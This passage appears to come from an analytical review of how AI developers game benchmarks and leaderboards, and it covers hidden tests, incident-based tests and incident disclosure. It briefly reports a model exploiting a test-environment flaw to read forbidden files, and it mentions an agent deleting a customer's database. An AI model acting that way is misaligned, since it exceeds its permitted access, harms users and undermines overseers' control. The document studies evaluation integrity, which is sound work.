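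Much less tuning may be enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that if a higher rank is worth 1,000 steps of training to a developer, tuning every model for about 4 steps would deter overtaking in the most difficult pair. The weaker model in that pair gained from training at only a third of the stronger one's rate. If both gained at the same rate, the researchers' formula would require about 70 steps.

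Tune-before-test removes a reason to game the cells a suite covers, but gives developers no new reason to work on the others. It could even discourage useful work, because a company that had spent years collecting Swahili data might lose much of its lead if the designer trained every competitor on Swahili before the test. The designer would also need training data for each cell and permission to fine-tune every model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the extra cost, and add that the procedure makes it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts during the evaluation.

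## How developers respond to broader, hidden and incident-based tests

Companies can raise a score without improving the product, and the best-documented examples come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, saw the scores privately and published only the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. They found no such versions from academic laboratories. Eight of the 13 researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

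### Luck and taste in private trials

Publishing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the error ranges, about 21 points on either side, overlap, so the difference could be chance. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from chance differences. If those are 95% ranges, the standard error is about 11 points, so the higher of two identical entries will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 a little over 20 points too high.

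The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

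New votes correct for luck, but some versions can also suit Arena's visitors better than others. If the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 31 points above their average and will keep that lead in new votes. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena argues that one purpose of testing is to help companies find the version people prefer. The benefit to other users depends on how closely their requests and tastes resemble those of Arena's visitors.

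Private trials also give companies data. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a fixed training budget and found that raising the share of training data from Arena from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena disputes that the result applies to its human votes, because a language model grades ArenaHard. The experiment shows that training towards a known mix of prompts can raise a model's score, but not that any particular company did this.

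Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena listed only 47 as retired.

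Companies may still test as many versions as Arena can handle and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and allow perhaps three versions at a time. The current rules remove much of the effect of luck, but companies can still choose the version that best suits the site.

### One model for every test

A related practice is to use different models for different benchmarks. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also report a suspicion that developers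 tailor training examples to SWE-bench, but they acknowledge that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove.

Developers gain less from testing many versions of a model and choosing the best when the benchmarks are broad and one version has to take them all. Suppose a developer has five versions that average 70% on each of ten benchmarks, with independent differences of about 3 points. The developer could report an average of about 73.5% by choosing the best version for each benchmark, but only about 71.1% by choosing one version for all ten, because a version that does well on one benchmark will often do worse on another. With 100 benchmarks, choosing the best single version adds only about a third of a point. An evaluator can enforce the single-version rule by requiring a model identifier and running all the tests on that version.

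### What recent release documents cover

The multilingual section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports two tests. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on Global MMLU in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU in ten Indian languages and English. Both tests consist of exam questions, so neither measures how well the model writes a letter or handles a harmful request in those languages. Anthropic gives only the average for each test, and the average could be 94% even if the model scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in one.

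The card's contents list includes four tests under "multimodal", among them OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test. It lists no audio or video tests. The model produces only text, so the lack of a speech-output test is reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, includes safety tests with requests that combine text and images. OpenAI reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful content, though the difference was not statistically significant, and generally better elsewhere.

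A company can translate a model's announcement into a language without reporting results in that language. The Swahili version of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. These test mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and the exploitation of software flaws, so they don't measure how well the model handles Swahili.

Developers publish some unflattering results. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks using everyday software, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, below two other Claude models at 80.6% and 79.9%. Anthropic also reports some held-out tests run by outsiders. On a legal benchmark, Fable 5.1 fully completed 19.1% of 1,235 public tasks and 16.7% of 120 held-out ones. The standard error of the held-out figure is about 3.4 points, and the two tests used different software and reasoning settings. The small difference is therefore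 not evidence of gaming, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount.

### How many datasets it takes to top a leaderboard

The rule for combining scores affects how easily a developer can reach first place by training on test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of datasets each model would have to train on to top a leaderboard. The calculations covered 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard's 24 difficult reasoning tasks.

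| Rule for ranking models | MMLU, median of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, median of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

When a benchmark's score is a plain average, a developer gains most by training on the datasets where the model has the most room to improve. For example, a model whose average over 57 subjects is 5 points below the leader's needs 5 × 57 = 285 more points in total to catch up. It can get them by raising just five subjects from 43% to 100%.

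Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. A huge lead on one task counts for no more than a narrow first place, so a developer usually has to improve on many tasks. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. A developer can always meet this condition by training a model to first place on half of them, which explains why the medians in the table are 29 and 12.

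The medians describe a typical model, but a model already near the top can reach first place by training on far fewer tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could do so with five or fewer tasks under a plain average, about 22 under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority. Mean win rate is the hardest rule for the typical model to manipulate, but it may not be the hardest for the strongest models.

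The calculation assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% without changing its other scores, and that rival models stay the same. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that training on leaked data may raise the score by less and may harm other abilities, in which case the developer would need more datasets. The developer could need fewer if training on one subject also helped with related ones. Some transfer seems likely because MMLU's subjects share a format and overlap in content.

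They also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets under mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Standard software still found exact answers for both benchmarks, so this difficulty gives little practical protection.

Adding neglected cells can make a plain average easier to manipulate. Suppose a model scores 90% in each of ten well-tested cells and 40% in each of ten neglected ones, and its average trails the leader's by 3 points. To catch up, it needs 60 more points across the 20 cells. It could gain them all by training on the answers in one neglected cell and scoring 100% there, but it would have to reach 100% in six well-tested cells for the same gain. An evaluator who adds a language in which models score poorly therefore has a particular reason to keep its items hidden.

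### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

A drawback of mean win rate is that adding a model can change the order of the others. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A leads by 60% to 40%. Then model C joins the leaderboard.

| Tasks | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| Three tasks | A, B, C |
| Two tasks | B, C, A |

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A leads with a win rate of 60% to B's 40%. A third model is then added that loses to B on all five tasks but beats A on the two that A had already lost to B. A now wins six of its ten comparisons, so its win rate is still 60%. B wins seven of ten and takes the lead with 70%, although neither A nor B has changed. A company could exploit this by entering a weaker model that beats a competitor's model on certain tasks.

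The reversal is possible only because A and B each beat the other on some tasks. If A beat B on all five, A would also beat every model that B beats, so adding a new model could not put B ahead. Split results are likely to be more common in a more diverse suite, where one model might be better in English and another in Swahili.

Zhang and Hardt studied this conflict in 2024. Gordienko and colleagues say that Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem to illustrate a trade-off between diversity and sensitivity. The theorem comes from voting theory and covers rules that combine several rankings of three or more options. Unless such a rule always follows the same voter, it cannot always meet three conditions at once, which are to produce a consistent order, to rank one option above another when every voter does, and to order any two options without regard to how voters rank the others. In a benchmark,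 each task acts as a voter that ranks the models.

A plain average avoids this instability because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so adding Model C does not change the averages of A and B. However, the average depends on how each task is scored, and a few tasks with large differences can decide the result. HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. In 2025, a newer HELM leaderboard switched to average scores, partly because win rates depended on which models the leaderboard included. An evaluator who wants mean win rate's resistance to manipulation could compare every model with a fixed reference group, so that new entries do not affect old results.

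### A simulation of hidden tests

Hiding test items makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but a hidden test may also reward different abilities from the public one. Researchers at Stanford and the University of British Columbia examined this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each simulation lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month.

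Developers' abilities have six dimensions: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. The market starts with four benchmarks and ends with 13, each weighting the six dimensions differently. In each round, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Consumers see the scores when they choose a system, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities and their own needs.

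Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely. They compared a market where all the tests were public with one where all were hidden. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in ten runs of each market, and fixed rules made them in another fifty runs of each.

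When language models made the decisions, hiding the tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When the decisions followed fixed rules, hiding the tests narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks and widened it on four.

The cause was a difference between the weights of the public and hidden tests. For example, suppose developers' systems score 80 on reasoning and 60 on knowledge. A public clinical test weighted 65% towards knowledge and 35% towards reasoning would give them 67. If the hidden version weighted the two equally, their score would rise to 70, although they would be no more useful to doctors. If the public test instead had 65% of its weight on reasoning, switching to equal weights would lower the score from 73 to 70. With satisfaction at 62 on both tests,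 the gap between score and satisfaction would grow on the clinical test and shrink on the reasoning test.

In the simulation, developers became stronger in reasoning than in knowledge because the benchmarks gave reasoning more weight. Across 11 benchmarks, hiding the test tended to widen the gap more where developers were relatively weak in the test's main ability (correlation −0.69 in the runs with language models in charge). In the runs with fixed rules, the gaps for Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened when the initial suite included a test of specialised knowledge.

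Hiding the tests while keeping the public weights had no consistent effect, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs. In the runs with fixed rules, 93–96% of the change came directly from applying different weights to the same abilities, and very little came from developers' response to the hidden tests. Dave and colleagues did not instruct any developers to target the hidden weights and represented memorisation and training towards known tasks only through the difference in weights.

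Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses because they chose the six dimensions, the benchmark weights and the consumers' needs. Measuring the gap only for consumers who care most about safety would change the direction for four of the 13 benchmarks. The results show that hiding a test can make its score less useful if the hidden items have a different mix, but the researchers do not estimate how often this happens or how real companies would react.

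An evaluator can reduce the risk by writing public and hidden items to the same specification, but designers may have reasons not to. For MultiLoKo, Hupkes and Bogoychev put questions from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the public half and questions from less visited pages in the hidden half, to test how well models generalise. A model could score lower on the hidden half because the facts are more obscure, even if it had never seen the public questions. Hiding a random sample of each kind of question would separate the effect of obscurity from the effect of having seen the public questions.

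### Narrow fixes for known failures

Tests based on incidents reward companies for fixing failures that have already happened. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations in which its existing models did not give ideal answers. These tests are immediately useful to the company, but they can overstate progress. Suppose a model fails at random 20% of the time on every prompt, and the evaluator collects prompts on which it failed once. The same model will pass 80% of those prompts on a second run without having improved. A fair comparison requires running both the old and new models on fresh prompts of the same kind.

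A company may also fix only the reported case, for example by training an agent to refuse one database command. Hidden variants can expose this, but only if there are enough of them. If the agent then passes 95% of 20 public cases but 55% of 20 hidden ones, the 40-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points. With five hidden cases, the standard error would be about 23 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

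OpenAI uses a similar check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Programs generate the prompts, and half of those in the test come from a program that OpenAI did not use to create training data. Comparing the two halves would show whether the model had learned to resist only the kind of attack it was trained on. But if both programs relied on the same tricks, the half from the unused program would be an easy test too.

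Readers also need to know whether a company wrote a test before or after training the model. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added details about which alignment tests it had built after training. It also explained how one test related to training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

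### Reasons to disclose or conceal

If every disclosed failure becomes a public test, companies may disclose less. In one run of the Stanford simulation, a critical incident reduced the market leader's share by 36 percentage points in a single month. A real company that expected even a fraction of that loss would have a strong reason to hide its failures. The simulation cannot show whether companies would do so, because all the actors learn of every incident at once.

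The incentive could also work the other way. A company that discovers a failure can start fixing it before anyone builds a test, while its rivals first learn of it from the disclosure. Disclosure then hurts the company less if many systems share the failure than if only its own product has it. None of the studies above observed a developer deciding whether to report a failure, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

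Companies disclose some incidents. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it for transparency. Readers cannot tell from published incidents how many others a company has kept private.

For comparison, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which runs the system, cannot punish anyone and removes identifying details before making reports public. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prevents the aviation regulator from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Airlines and other operators must separately report accidents to the authorities.

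| | Confidential aviation reports | Mandatory AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual workers | The developer |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Main events covered | Near misses, errors and unsafe conditions | Serious incidents |
| Main reason to report | Safety, with protection from most penalties | Legal duty |

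Confidential reports can show how failures happen, including near misses that a company might not have to report, but they are poor evidence of how common failures are. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using its reports to estimate total frequency or trends. A legal duty to report can produce more complete counts of serious events if companies detect and classify them correctly. However, California's SB 53 mainly covers events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. An incident in which a coding agent deleted a customer's database would not normally qualify, although it could provide a valuable test.

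Aviation's incident-reporting system may not transfer easily to AI. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so an anonymous report can be useful to all of them and hard to trace. Only a few companies develop leading AI models, so the details of an incident may identify the company even if the report doesn't name it. Customers may also see a failure before the developer's employees do. A reporting system for AI would therefore need to accept reports from customers and outside researchers, and to delay publishing some details or make them less specific.

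### Protection, credit and independent funding

Employees most need protection for reporting a failure when their company does not want to publish it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees with safety responsibilities who report catastrophic dangers. It does not protect the company from enforcement, as aviation workers can be protected. Extending that protection to companies could encourage disclosure, but it might also let a careless developer escape penalties. Excluding accidents and crimes, as aviation does, is one way to limit that risk.

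Evaluators could also give companies credit for disclosing failures, but this rating should be separate from the performance score. If each report added half a point to that score, a company with ten failures could gain 5 points and overtake a better system. The disclosure rating could consider how quickly the company reported a failure, whether outsiders could reproduce it and whether a fix worked on hidden variants. Counting underlying causes instead of reports would remove the reward for splitting one problem into many. A short delay before publishing a test based on the failure would give every developer time to protect its users.

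These measures may work, but the aviation comparison does not show how AI companies would respond to them. A trial could randomly assign some reporting companies a delay or public credit, then compare the number and usefulness of their reports with those from the other companies. Because there are only a few leading developers, the trial would also need to include smaller companies that build products on their models.

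Independent funding addresses a different problem, the conflict of interest when a developer pays for a benchmark and then uses it to advertise a model. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's creation of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model. Branford and Kraft report that the two organizations kept the partnership secret until o3's release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders therefore could not take the funding into account when they first saw the score, though this does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

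Public agencies or a pooled industry fund could pay for hidden tests without letting any one developer choose the topics. The fund could also reserve money for languages and uses that bring companies little revenue. Evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so they would also need rules on access and conflicts of interest. Dave and colleagues ran a small comparison of simulated markets with and without such conflicts, including fees for submitting models. The conflicts changed market concentration in opposite directions depending on whether language models or fixed rules made the companies' decisions.
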